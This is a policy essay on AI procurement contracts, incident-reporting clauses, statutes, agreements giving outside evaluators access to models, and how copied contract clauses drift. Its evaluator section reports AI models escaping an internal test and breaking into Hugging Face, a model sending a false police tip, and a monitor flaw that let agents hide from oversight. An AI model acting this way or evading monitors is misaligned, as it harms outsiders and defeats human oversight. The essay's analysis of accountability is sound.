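The EU's clauses began as *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), a draft by Naves, a lawyer at the firm Pels Rijcken. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025. According to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the set contains a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, a light version for other systems, and a commentary. The full version, the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it is a working document, not an official position, and that buyers who use it bear full responsibility.

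The full version is detailed on risk management, record-keeping and audits, but the buyer has to describe the system, its purpose, its data and the measures for transparency and security. The annex on accuracy consists of one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." A small town that needs a model contract because it has no AI experts will struggle to follow it. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and also finds little in the commentary on how to put the clauses into practice.

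*EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a contributed article from the IAPP, says the clauses are quickly becoming a reference for private contracts too. That is one contributor's impression, and there seems to be no public count of contracts that use them.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote its clauses with help from the government's own lawyers, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327*. It has since built them into a complete contract, its *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. Buyers choose between two sets of AI clauses, one for off-the-shelf products and one for products that the seller adapts or builds, and fill in dozens of blanks. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) note in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* that the clauses are not mandatory, but they expect other customers to copy parts of them. The Australian government's AI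 plan for the public service, however, will require all suppliers on whole-of-government arrangements to disclose any plans to use AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

The US library began after staff in San José, California, asked companies about privacy and data use, found them reluctant to answer, and learned that other governments had the same problem. City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* dates the first meeting, of about 50 agencies, to November 2023 and the first published templates to March 2024. The resulting GovAI Coalition offers a Vendor Agreement, an addendum for contracts to buy AI, and invites agencies to "borrow, edit, and adopt" its templates.

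The GovAI Coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The slides don't report how many of them had used the Vendor Agreement, and joining a coalition is much easier than changing a contract.

The AI Act also provides for a clause library that would cover contracts between companies. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, and lets the Commission's AI Office recommend voluntary model terms for that agreement. The AI Office does not appear to have issued any yet.

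### From the library to the buyer's own template

A library can also serve suppliers. The Society for Computers and Law's *AI Clauses Project* (2023) prints pro-supplier and pro-customer versions of its clauses side by side. A supplier's lawyer can copy the pro-supplier version and truthfully tell the customer that the wording comes from a respected library.

Some US public bodies have taken the more reliable step of changing their own standard documents. The City of San Francisco added AI provisions to its contract templates in January 2026. Washington's transit authority, WMATA, has a standard annex called *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms* (2026), and the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* includes an addendum of requirements for AI systems. A purchasing officer who starts from one of these documents gets the AI terms without having to look for them.

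Existing contracts are slower to change. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists calls for standard AI clauses in state contracts and notes that some contracts last a decade or more.

The best evidence on how suppliers respond to a shared public template concerns another GovAI document, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions for suppliers about their product, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people who had written or used them. Sixteen sheets got the top score for explaining what the product was for. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, and 21 contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

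Suppliers had reasons to be vague. The Coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, so companies treated them partly as advertising, and the Coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete. When asked about performance, one supplier reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time." Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation, and one agency got franker answers from a supplier that trusted it.

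Unlike a FactSheet, an incident report is a contractual duty and usually goes privately to one customer. But in both, a company describes its own weaknesses and faces legal consequences if it is candid. A clause that requires only "details of the incident" will probably produce answers similar to those in FactSheets.

### The parts of an incident-reporting clause

An incident-reporting clause has to specify which events the supplier must report, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, who receives the report, what it contains and what happens if the supplier doesn't report. The table compares the EU clauses, the Australian clauses for off-the-shelf products, and contract text between the City of Everett, Washington, and the software supplier Govstream. The Everett text covers some of the same topics as the GovAI Vendor Agreement but may not be copied from it.

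| | EU | Australia | Everett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system doesn't meet the contract's requirements | An AI incident or hazard | Alleged harm or near-harm, or behavior that breaks the requirements |
| Clock starts | When the supplier has reason to think so | When the seller knows or suspects | On the city's request, or when the supplier discovers the behavior |
| Deadline | None for the notice; correction must be immediate | Immediately | Promptly |
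| Recipient | The buyer | The buyer | The city |
| Content | Not specified | Not specified | Findings of the investigation, or possible effects on services |
| Remedy | Default if the supplier doesn't fix defects found in an audit | The buyer's general rights | The city can demand an immediate halt |

Suppose a city's benefits chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she doesn't qualify for help, so she doesn't apply. This is probably an AI incident under the Australian wording, because it includes harm to a person's rights and disruption to government services. It is clearly one under Everett's wording, because that lists false information as an example.

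The EU clauses have a narrower trigger. The supplier must tell the buyer when the system doesn't conform to the contract, and conformity depends partly on what the buyer wrote in the annexes. If the accuracy annex requires 95% and the chatbot is right 96% of the time, one wrong answer doesn't show a breach of that requirement. If the buyer left the annex blank, it is hard to say which errors would show a breach. The clauses also require the supplier to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but don't require it to send those reports to the buyer.

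A reporting trigger can also be too broad. Australian buyers can add an optional clause requiring the seller to report whenever the system produces incorrect outputs. A language model used by thousands of people does that every day, so the seller would have to send constant notices or ignore the clause. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

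When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If it starts only when the supplier confirms an incident, it may never start. The Australian clause avoids most of this problem by starting the period once an incident is suspected. The EU wording goes further, because a supplier can have "reason to consider" that something is wrong without having looked into it.

Everett's investigation clause applies only when the city requests an investigation, so the city must first learn of the problem. A separate clause partly addresses this by requiring Govstream to monitor the system regularly and report any violations it finds. The EU clauses also include an optional right for the buyer to see the system's logs in real time, which gives the buyer another way to find problems.

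A duty to notify "immediately" is easier to argue about than a 72-hour deadline, although it sounds stricter. For data breaches, the Australian template requires the seller to notify the buyer immediately and send a report within 72 hours or another period that the buyer inserts. The AI clause requires only the immediate notice. An early draft of the US federal AI clause also required daily updates after a security incident, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).

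A clause that requires the supplier to notify the buyer of incidents works only if someone at the buyer is responsible for acting on the notice. Under the City of San José's internal plan, staff report events such as declining accuracy or suspected bias to a designated officer, who decides whether they warrant a formal response. Some of these events may be visible only to the supplier, so the plan also depends on a clause that requires the supplier to report them.

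The Australian template has stricter reporting rules for some other problems than for AI incidents. If a court criticizes the seller's conduct in a way that could hurt its reputation, the seller must give the date and say whether key staff were involved. The buyer can demand a remediation plan within 10 business days and can terminate the contract if the seller doesn't comply. The AI clause doesn't specify what the notice must contain or set a specific penalty for failing to give it. The buyer can require a plan to fix a suspected breach, but only after learning that there might have been one.

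The template also discourages honest reporting. A seller that becomes aware of an AI incident or hazard must stop the system immediately, and a hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to harm. This rule makes sense for a system that is injuring people, but it gives a seller that finds a minor fault a strong reason to decide that the fault isn't a hazard. Everett's approach, in which the city decides whether to halt the system, seems more likely to produce early reports.

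Both government templates contain mistakes that buyers may copy. The EU clauses define the system's intended purpose by reference to Annex B, but the space for describing it is in Annex A. The Australian clause that lets buyers of off-the-shelf products approve a change of AI model refers to requests under clause 44.3, but those buyers are told to delete the set of clauses that includes 44.3.

### What the statutes require

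Three statutes impose reporting duties that no supplier can negotiate away:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful models | Large developers of such models | Providers of high-risk systems |
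| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 15 days from awareness |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The national market surveillance authority |

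The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the main ones until at least December 2027.

California's law covers only extreme events. These include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk," which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York's definitions are similar. Article 73 is broader because it includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

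A contract can require reports of failures below these thresholds. California's emergency office would not be interested in the benefits chatbot's wrong advice, but the city that bought the chatbot would want to know about it. A contract can also require that reports go to the customer, who may need to switch a system off the same day. California exempts the reports it receives from public records requests, so a hospital using the same model might never hear of them. A contract can also require the hospital to tell the supplier about a failure in time for the supplier to meet its own statutory deadline.

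A statute helps a contract clause mainly by making it cheaper to accept. A developer that must report serious incidents to a regulator already needs people to detect and describe them, so sending a copy to customers costs little more. In the invented example of a clause that cost its drafter $10,000, no drafter would switch even if every competitor did. If a statute already required most of that work and the extra cost fell to $2,000, a drafter would gain from switching, but only once it expected 70% of other deals to use the clause, so someone would still have to switch first.

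The statute could also work against the clause. A supplier's lawyer may argue that the company already reports to the state and shouldn't have to report twice, or may offer to copy the statute's definition into the contract. California's definition would look serious in a contract for a benefits chatbot, but it would almost never apply.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described this kind of behavior in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and considered the overall impact of such incidents minimal. Fortune reported that month, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the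 tip "unacceptable."

The police had no contract with Anthropic that covered the model's activity, so none of the clauses above would have required anyone to notify them. Suppose, though, that the police had been a customer with one of these clauses in their contract.

The EU wording probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the tip, because the clauses apply to the system described in the contract, and the model sent the tip while Anthropic was testing or using it internally. Everett's wording is similarly limited to incidents involving the product that the supplier provides to the city.

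The Australian wording comes closest to covering the false murder tip. The tip could plausibly lead the police to question an innocent person, which would make it a hazard even though no harm followed. The template also defines "AI System" as almost any AI system, not just the one the buyer is paying for, so the clause, read literally, could cover a test on Anthropic's own computers. However, a court might well decide that the drafters meant only the product supplied.

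Even then, the duty would have started only when Anthropic knew or suspected what had happened. If Anthropic had noticed the tip after 57 days and told the police on day 60, it would have met a 72-hour deadline. A clause would have made a real difference only if it also required Anthropic to look for problems. If Anthropic had promised to review the logs of every test with live internet access within a week, and to report problems within 72 hours, the police would have heard within 10 days.

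The statutes would not have helped either. Nobody died or was injured, so the tip falls outside California's definition, and a small model like Haiku may not have been trained with enough computing power for the law to cover it. New York's law was not yet in effect, and Article 73 applies to high-risk systems on the EU market.

A customer could ask Anthropic to promise to warn any outsider whose systems a model had wrongly used. But the customer would be using its bargaining power to protect strangers, and most customers can't change Anthropic's terms anyway. A statute is better suited to this. Data-breach laws already require a credit bureau that loses people's records to tell them, even though most of them never chose to deal with the bureau.

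## Agreements that give outside evaluators access to models

An incident-reporting clause takes effect after something has gone wrong. Outside evaluators can look for problems earlier, but they need a developer's permission to test unreleased models or see internal systems, and the terms of that permission limit what they can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time.

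### What the agreement has to settle

An access agreement can give evaluators a version of a new model without the safeguards in the customer version. If an evaluator tests whether the customer version could help someone break into a company's computers, the model may refuse most of the requests, so the test measures its refusals rather than its ability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that two nonprofit evaluators, METR and SecureBio, have tested versions without these safeguards.

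The stage of development at which evaluators get access also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught this behavior. Apollo carries out external evaluations itself, so it has an interest in wider access, but it is right about the timing because the break-in happened during internal testing.

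An evaluator with API access can see what a model does but learns very little about how the developer controls it. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems that oversee Anthropic's internal AI agents. Those systems monitored only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting could hide an agent from them. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

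Too little time or computing power can make a dangerous model look safe. If a model succeeds at a harmful task on average once in 200 independent attempts, an evaluator who has time and computing power for only 100 attempts has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing no successes. With 1,000 attempts, the chance falls below 1%. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days there and needed six. Even then, they couldn't query the model involved, and they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

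Developers also want to read the report before publication. Letting them correct factual errors does little harm, but letting them remove anything nonpublic can deprive readers of evidence they need. An exit clause goes furthest, because it lets the developer block the findings altogether. In the version that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. That would be useful, because readers who know that a developer hosted five assessments but can find only three reports may suspect that the other two went badly.

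Even a strict confidentiality clause can't guarantee secrecy, because courts can order disclosure. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An agreement therefore needs to specify what the evaluator will do if a court demands its notes, such as warning the developer and asking the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

Payment and the hope of being invited back can both bias an evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company's money, but each company could still refuse to invite back an evaluator who criticized it.

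### What is public about government agreements

The US government's testing center has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. The center, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that housed the center, describes the work as pre-release evaluations and other research in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

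The contracts do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which terms the renegotiation changed or who decides what the center may publish. But the renegotiation shows that the terms of the first agreements could be changed. The center had only two companies to persuade, whereas changing a government bond takes the consent of many investors.

Even less seems to be public about the terms on which Britain's AI Security Institute tests models. In 2025 the British government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are general, nonbinding statements about cooperation. Some of the institute's results are public, such as its evaluation of how easily people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which OpenAI included in the model's system card, a public safety report.

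### What private evaluators have disclosed

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

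The fullest account of the terms comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception:

- **Access:** Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.
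- **Staff:** OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends.
- **Payment:** Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
- **Publication:** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- **Disputes:** Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the unredacted findings.

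The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce found the same tendency in another unreleased model, it could warn OpenAI and the committee but not the public.

Apollo has more time and is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo seems to have used this right already. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users. If so, a final finding of "no evidence" would mean very little, but readers would know why because Apollo had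 disclosed the limits.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Evaluators have tried to set standard terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organizations that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. In September 2026 it added an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with five conditions for embedded assessments. The letter has more than 200 signatures, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, signed as individuals and not for their employers.

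Transluce's agreement with OpenAI came two months later and meets some of the conditions:

| The Forum's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their reports | Transluce controls its report and takes no fee, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Developers host several organizations with different expertise | OpenAI signed agreements with four |
| Developers can redact only to protect specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property | OpenAI can request redaction of any nonpublic information |
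| Evaluators can speak freely to the company's oversight bodies | Transluce can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits | Transluce's announcement mentions none |
| Access matches that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's |

(The third and fourth rows both come from the Forum's condition on transparency.)

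Transluce chairs the group that wrote these conditions, and its chief executive signed the letter, yet it accepted terms that fell short of them. This was probably sensible for a short pilot, since the alternative may have been no access at all, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Still, the case shows that a published standard has little effect when the developer is free to refuse it. The Forum can recommend terms, but it has no equivalent of a government buyer's power to withhold a contract.

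AEF-1 has had more success, perhaps because much of it concerns what evaluators disclose. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of the OpenAI pilot, and METR has used its checklist in published reports. An evaluator can fill in the checklist without asking the developer to change anything, as long as their agreement allows the evaluator to describe its terms. So the way evaluators describe access can become standard even if the access varies from deal to deal.

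A standard checklist can also repeat the same gap in every evaluation that uses it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No." Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently revealed the talks without being prompted by the checklist. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

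Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't allow the developer under assessment to control the evaluator, but does allow that developer's competitor to do so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A later version of the checklist could easily close both gaps.

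### Safe harbors for evaluators

Many people who test AI models have no access agreement and use ordinary accounts. A serious test may involve requests that the usage policy forbids, so the developer could suspend the account or sue.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor, which protects researchers from losing their accounts. In 2025, Longpre and a larger group extended the idea to what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed standard flaw reports, rules of engagement for researchers, and disclosure programs with legal protection. They also proposed a system for sending each report to everyone it affects, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's.

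Negotiated agreements can include the same protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. This promise would matter most for tests that resemble attacks, such as METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring. But if it covered only tests the developer had approved individually, an evaluator who followed up an unexpected finding would risk legal action.

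A safe harbor suits a template better than most access terms do because a developer can make one public promise to all researchers without deciding how much of its internal systems each may see. The promise burdens the developer that drafts it, but in return the developer gets reports of flaws that researchers might otherwise keep to themselves or post online. In a precedent from computer security, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency directed federal agencies in 2020 to publish policies for outsiders who find security flaws, and it recommends promising not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. This directive helped spread the text, as an order did for the GSA's AI clause.

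### Signs that later agreements follow earlier ones

Mass copying of the kind seen in eviction court can't explain much about these agreements, because there are few of them and both developers and evaluators can afford to have lawyers read every clause. OpenAI announced four agreements in November, and the US center has announced agreements with five developers.

With so few agreements, however, an early one may have a lot of influence. A lawyer drafting the second agreement has only the first to work from, and switching to a new form takes effort even when nobody much likes the old one.

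There are some signs that OpenAI started from a common form when it wrote its agreements with evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) presents a single set of protocols for all four evaluators, covering matters such as the secure workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce differ in length and in what the evaluators will study, as one would expect if OpenAI had filled in the details of a common form.

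In the August investigation by METR and Redwood, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The Forum then called for much narrower limits on redaction, but Transluce's November agreement still lets OpenAI seek redaction of nonpublic information in general. The evidence from leases and settlements suggests that this kind of term will last, because it favors the party that controls the deal.

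A term that favors evaluators, the right to disclose limits on their work, may also have spread. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, left out some context without marking each omission. The August report on the Hugging Face incident discussed how significant its redactions were. In November, Transluce secured the right to disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo secured the right to explain the limits of its work. Each agreement may have borrowed from the last, or the evaluators may all have been following AEF-1.

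All of this evidence comes from summaries of the agreements. Summaries can't show whether the agreements share wording, since two agreements can have the same effect in different words. No public record shows who wrote the first drafts. Publishing the signed agreements, with any real secrets removed, would quickly show how much text they share.

Evaluators may be more able to use their own contract templates when they deal with several developers at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR nonpublic information and let it publish without their approval. A developer may accept such a term more easily when its competitors are accepting it too.

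Copying contract language may become more important as assessments become routine. Charnock and colleagues point out that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent annual audit. They recommend contract templates to save the cost of drafting each agreement separately, but leave writing the templates to future work.

### The case for bespoke terms

Some differences between agreements are justified. An evaluator who attacks live monitoring systems might set off false alarms, disrupt other work or learn how to evade the monitors, and so needs supervision, company devices and strict rules about notes. Those precautions are unnecessary for an evaluator who sends questions to a finished model, which poses little danger to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the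 leading developers, calls for assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose." Developers have an obvious interest in flexible terms, but their concern about security is reasonable.

Evaluators have their own reason to avoid standardizing too early. Current agreements are pilots, and a template based on them might make six weeks of limited access look normal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. A contract can provide the access and resources but can't easily make executives act on the findings.

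As a compromise, the parties could standardize a few levels of access instead of a whole contract. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes a set of access levels to match the code's different standards. Two parties could name a level in their agreement and spend their time on the unusual details.

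The lesson of the Boston settlement forms applies to the rest of the agreement. A template could leave blanks for the systems, dates and security measures, but it should have the safe harbor and the limits on redaction already written in.

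## How copied clauses drift from their source

Printing a protection in a template helps only if later copies keep it. Suppose a clause library publishes a clause that gives an AI supplier 72 hours to report a serious incident. The clause could drift in four ways:

- Edits accumulate. One lawyer changes "72 hours" to "three business days," and the next adds "where practicable."
- Someone leaves out part of it. A lawyer copies the clause without the definition of a serious incident.
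- The words stay the same, but people forget what they mean. Ten years later, nobody remembers which failures the drafters had in mind.
- The clause cites another document, which then changes. If it defines incidents by reference to the supplier's own safety policy, the supplier can narrow the duty without touching the contract.

A lawyer who compares the contract with the library's text will find any edits or omissions, but not whether people have forgotten what the clause means or whether a document it cites has changed.

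### How small copying errors add up

Suppose lawyers copy each contract from the one before, and each copy has the same chance, *f*, of keeping the clause intact. After *n* copies, the chance that the clause is still intact is

> fⁿ

| Copies in the chain | 98% fidelity per copy | 99.9% fidelity per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |

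If a fairly careful lawyer damages one clause in fifty each time a contract is copied, about a third of the clauses would have some damage after 20 copies, each made from the last.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step doesn't depend on what happened earlier, which is rarely quite true. A lawyer who spots a missing definition may put it back, and a lawyer whose client dislikes the clause may weaken it every time. An early error also passes to every contract that descends from the faulty copy, so one family of contracts may have lost the definition while another still has it. The formula also counts every change as damage, although some edits improve a clause.

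A central template keeps copying errors from accumulating. If 20 lawyers each copy the published original, every contract is one step from the source, and about 98% of the clauses will be intact however many contracts there are. But a mistake in the original is copied into every contract, as the faulty cross-references in the European and Australian AI clauses could be.

### Merger agreements and accumulated edits

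Text can change quickly when lawyers copy from one deal to the next. Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, collected 12,407 agreements that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 1994 and 2014. They used software to count how many words someone would have to insert or delete to turn one agreement into another, and treated the closest earlier agreement as the source.

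Agreements most commonly shared about half their text with their source. The median number of edits was 21,866, in documents of about 27,000 words. Replacing a word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so if every change was a replacement, lawyers replaced about 11,000 words, or 40% of the text.

If each copy kept half of its source's text, an eighth of the original would remain after three copies and almost nothing after ten. Measured similarity can't fall that far, because even unrelated merger agreements score about 20%. But after ten generations, an agreement was barely more similar to its ancestor than a randomly chosen agreement was.

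Anderson and Manns consider much of this editing cosmetic and think it mainly adds to clients' bills. Their best evidence is that when the same company made several acquisitions, its agreements were usually more than 70% alike, so heavy rewriting can't always be necessary. However, they compared each source with the signed contract, which includes changes the other side negotiated, and they measured differences in wording, not meaning. Buccola and Hoffman suggest that some terms, such as a seller's assurances about its business, vary because the parties bargain over small departures from earlier deals.

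Some new wording is useful. Harvard law professor John Coates studied top-up options, which let a buyer acquire the last few shares it needs to finish a takeover quickly. Deals with these options closed about 18 days sooner.

Closer attention from lawyers doesn't necessarily stop drift. *Are M&A Lawyers Really Better?* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2021) compared governing-law clauses in four types of deal from 2010 to 2020. Lawyers on private equity takeovers revised the clause more than bond lawyers did, but their contracts also contained more obsolete wording. Choi, Gulati and Scott suspect that these lawyers fix a problem by pasting in a whole passage from another contract, including any obsolete wording in it.

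AI drafting tools could make this worse. *M&A Agreements* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com Blog, reports a complaint from Melissa Sawyer, of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, that such tools help lawyers assemble "Frankenstein drafts" from many sources in record time. Lawyers could use the same tools to compare a draft with a library's original in seconds.

Forms with fixed text and blanks drift less. Anderson and Manns give the example of the Master Agreement, a standard contract published by a trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which covers hundreds of trillions of dollars of derivatives. Users change the details and leave the main text alone, so the tenth copy is hardly further from the original than the second.

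In 2011 the American Bar Association published a model merger agreement that hundreds of lawyers had worked on for more than 15 years. Only one agreement in the study was more than 50% similar to it. The data end only three years after the model was published, but this early result is discouraging for a text with such strong backing.

### A bond clause that lawyers stopped understanding

For more than a century, government bonds have contained a pari passu (Latin for "with equal step") clause. In its traditional form, it promises that the bonds rank equally with the country's other comparable foreign debt. Mitu Gulati, a law professor and former bond lawyer, describes it in Credit Slips' *Anderson and Nyarko's Cool New Papers on Contract Evolution* as an obscure clause that lawyers repeat because nobody remembers its purpose and they are too scared to delete it.

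Lawyers kept changing the pari passu clause in sovereign bonds. Some versions promised that the bonds would rank equally "in right of payment," a few promised equal payment outright, and others made the promise subject to the country's mandatory laws. *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (Credit Slips, 2012) found that wording suggesting equal payment had become more common over time, and that most of the lawyers' explanations didn't fit the data.

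After Argentina defaulted, most of its bondholders accepted reduced payments, but some held out for the full amount. They argued that the extra words, "in right of payment", barred Argentina from paying the other bondholders unless it also paid the holdouts. A New York court agreed in December 2011, an appeals court upheld the decision, and Argentina eventually settled for billions of dollars.

If lawyers had chosen each version deliberately, only countries with the wording in dispute would have needed to change their bonds. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, tested this with 691 bond offerings by 90 governments from June 2011 to December 2016:

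| Version of the clause | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally (the original) | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally in right of payment | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Subject to mandatory local law | 47.2% | 21.5% |

Countries returned to the original wording whether their variations had helped or hurt them. In 12 cases, a government even gave up the exception for local law, which had protected it against holdouts. Choi and colleagues conclude that the variations were closer to random mutations than to deliberate choices.

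Another possible explanation is that the IMF was promoting the original wording and reporting on which countries had adopted it. The study responds that the IMF wouldn't have wanted governments to lose protection against holdouts. But this isn't conclusive because, as the study acknowledges, the IMF may simply have wanted everyone to use the same clause.

In nearly three years after the ruling, only three governments changed the core of the clause. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi et al., 2017) reports that governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected text in the meantime. Most of the change came after a series of meetings in October 2014, where leading lawyers and officials discussed a common fix. Two of the study's authors had organized one of the meetings to find out why nobody had changed the clause.

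Lawyers had reasons to wait. Nobody wanted to go first, and correcting the clause in new bonds might have suggested that the clause in old bonds meant what the court said. A developer that clarifies an unclear safety clause could have the same worry about its existing contracts.

Lawyers had changed a much more complicated clause faster. In 2000, a Brussels court adopted a similar reading of pari passu in a case involving Peru. Market participants responded by adding detailed voting rules to collective action clauses, and agreed on them in only about two and a half years. Lawyers could have solved the pari passu problem by deleting a few words. Choi and colleagues suggest that the voting rules changed faster because everyone understood them.

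Even after the market repaired the wording, courts kept reinterpreting the old text. Later New York rulings established that a country doesn't break the promise merely by paying one creditor and not another (Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable, 2018). The apparent meaning of an old bond could therefore change twice without any change in its text.

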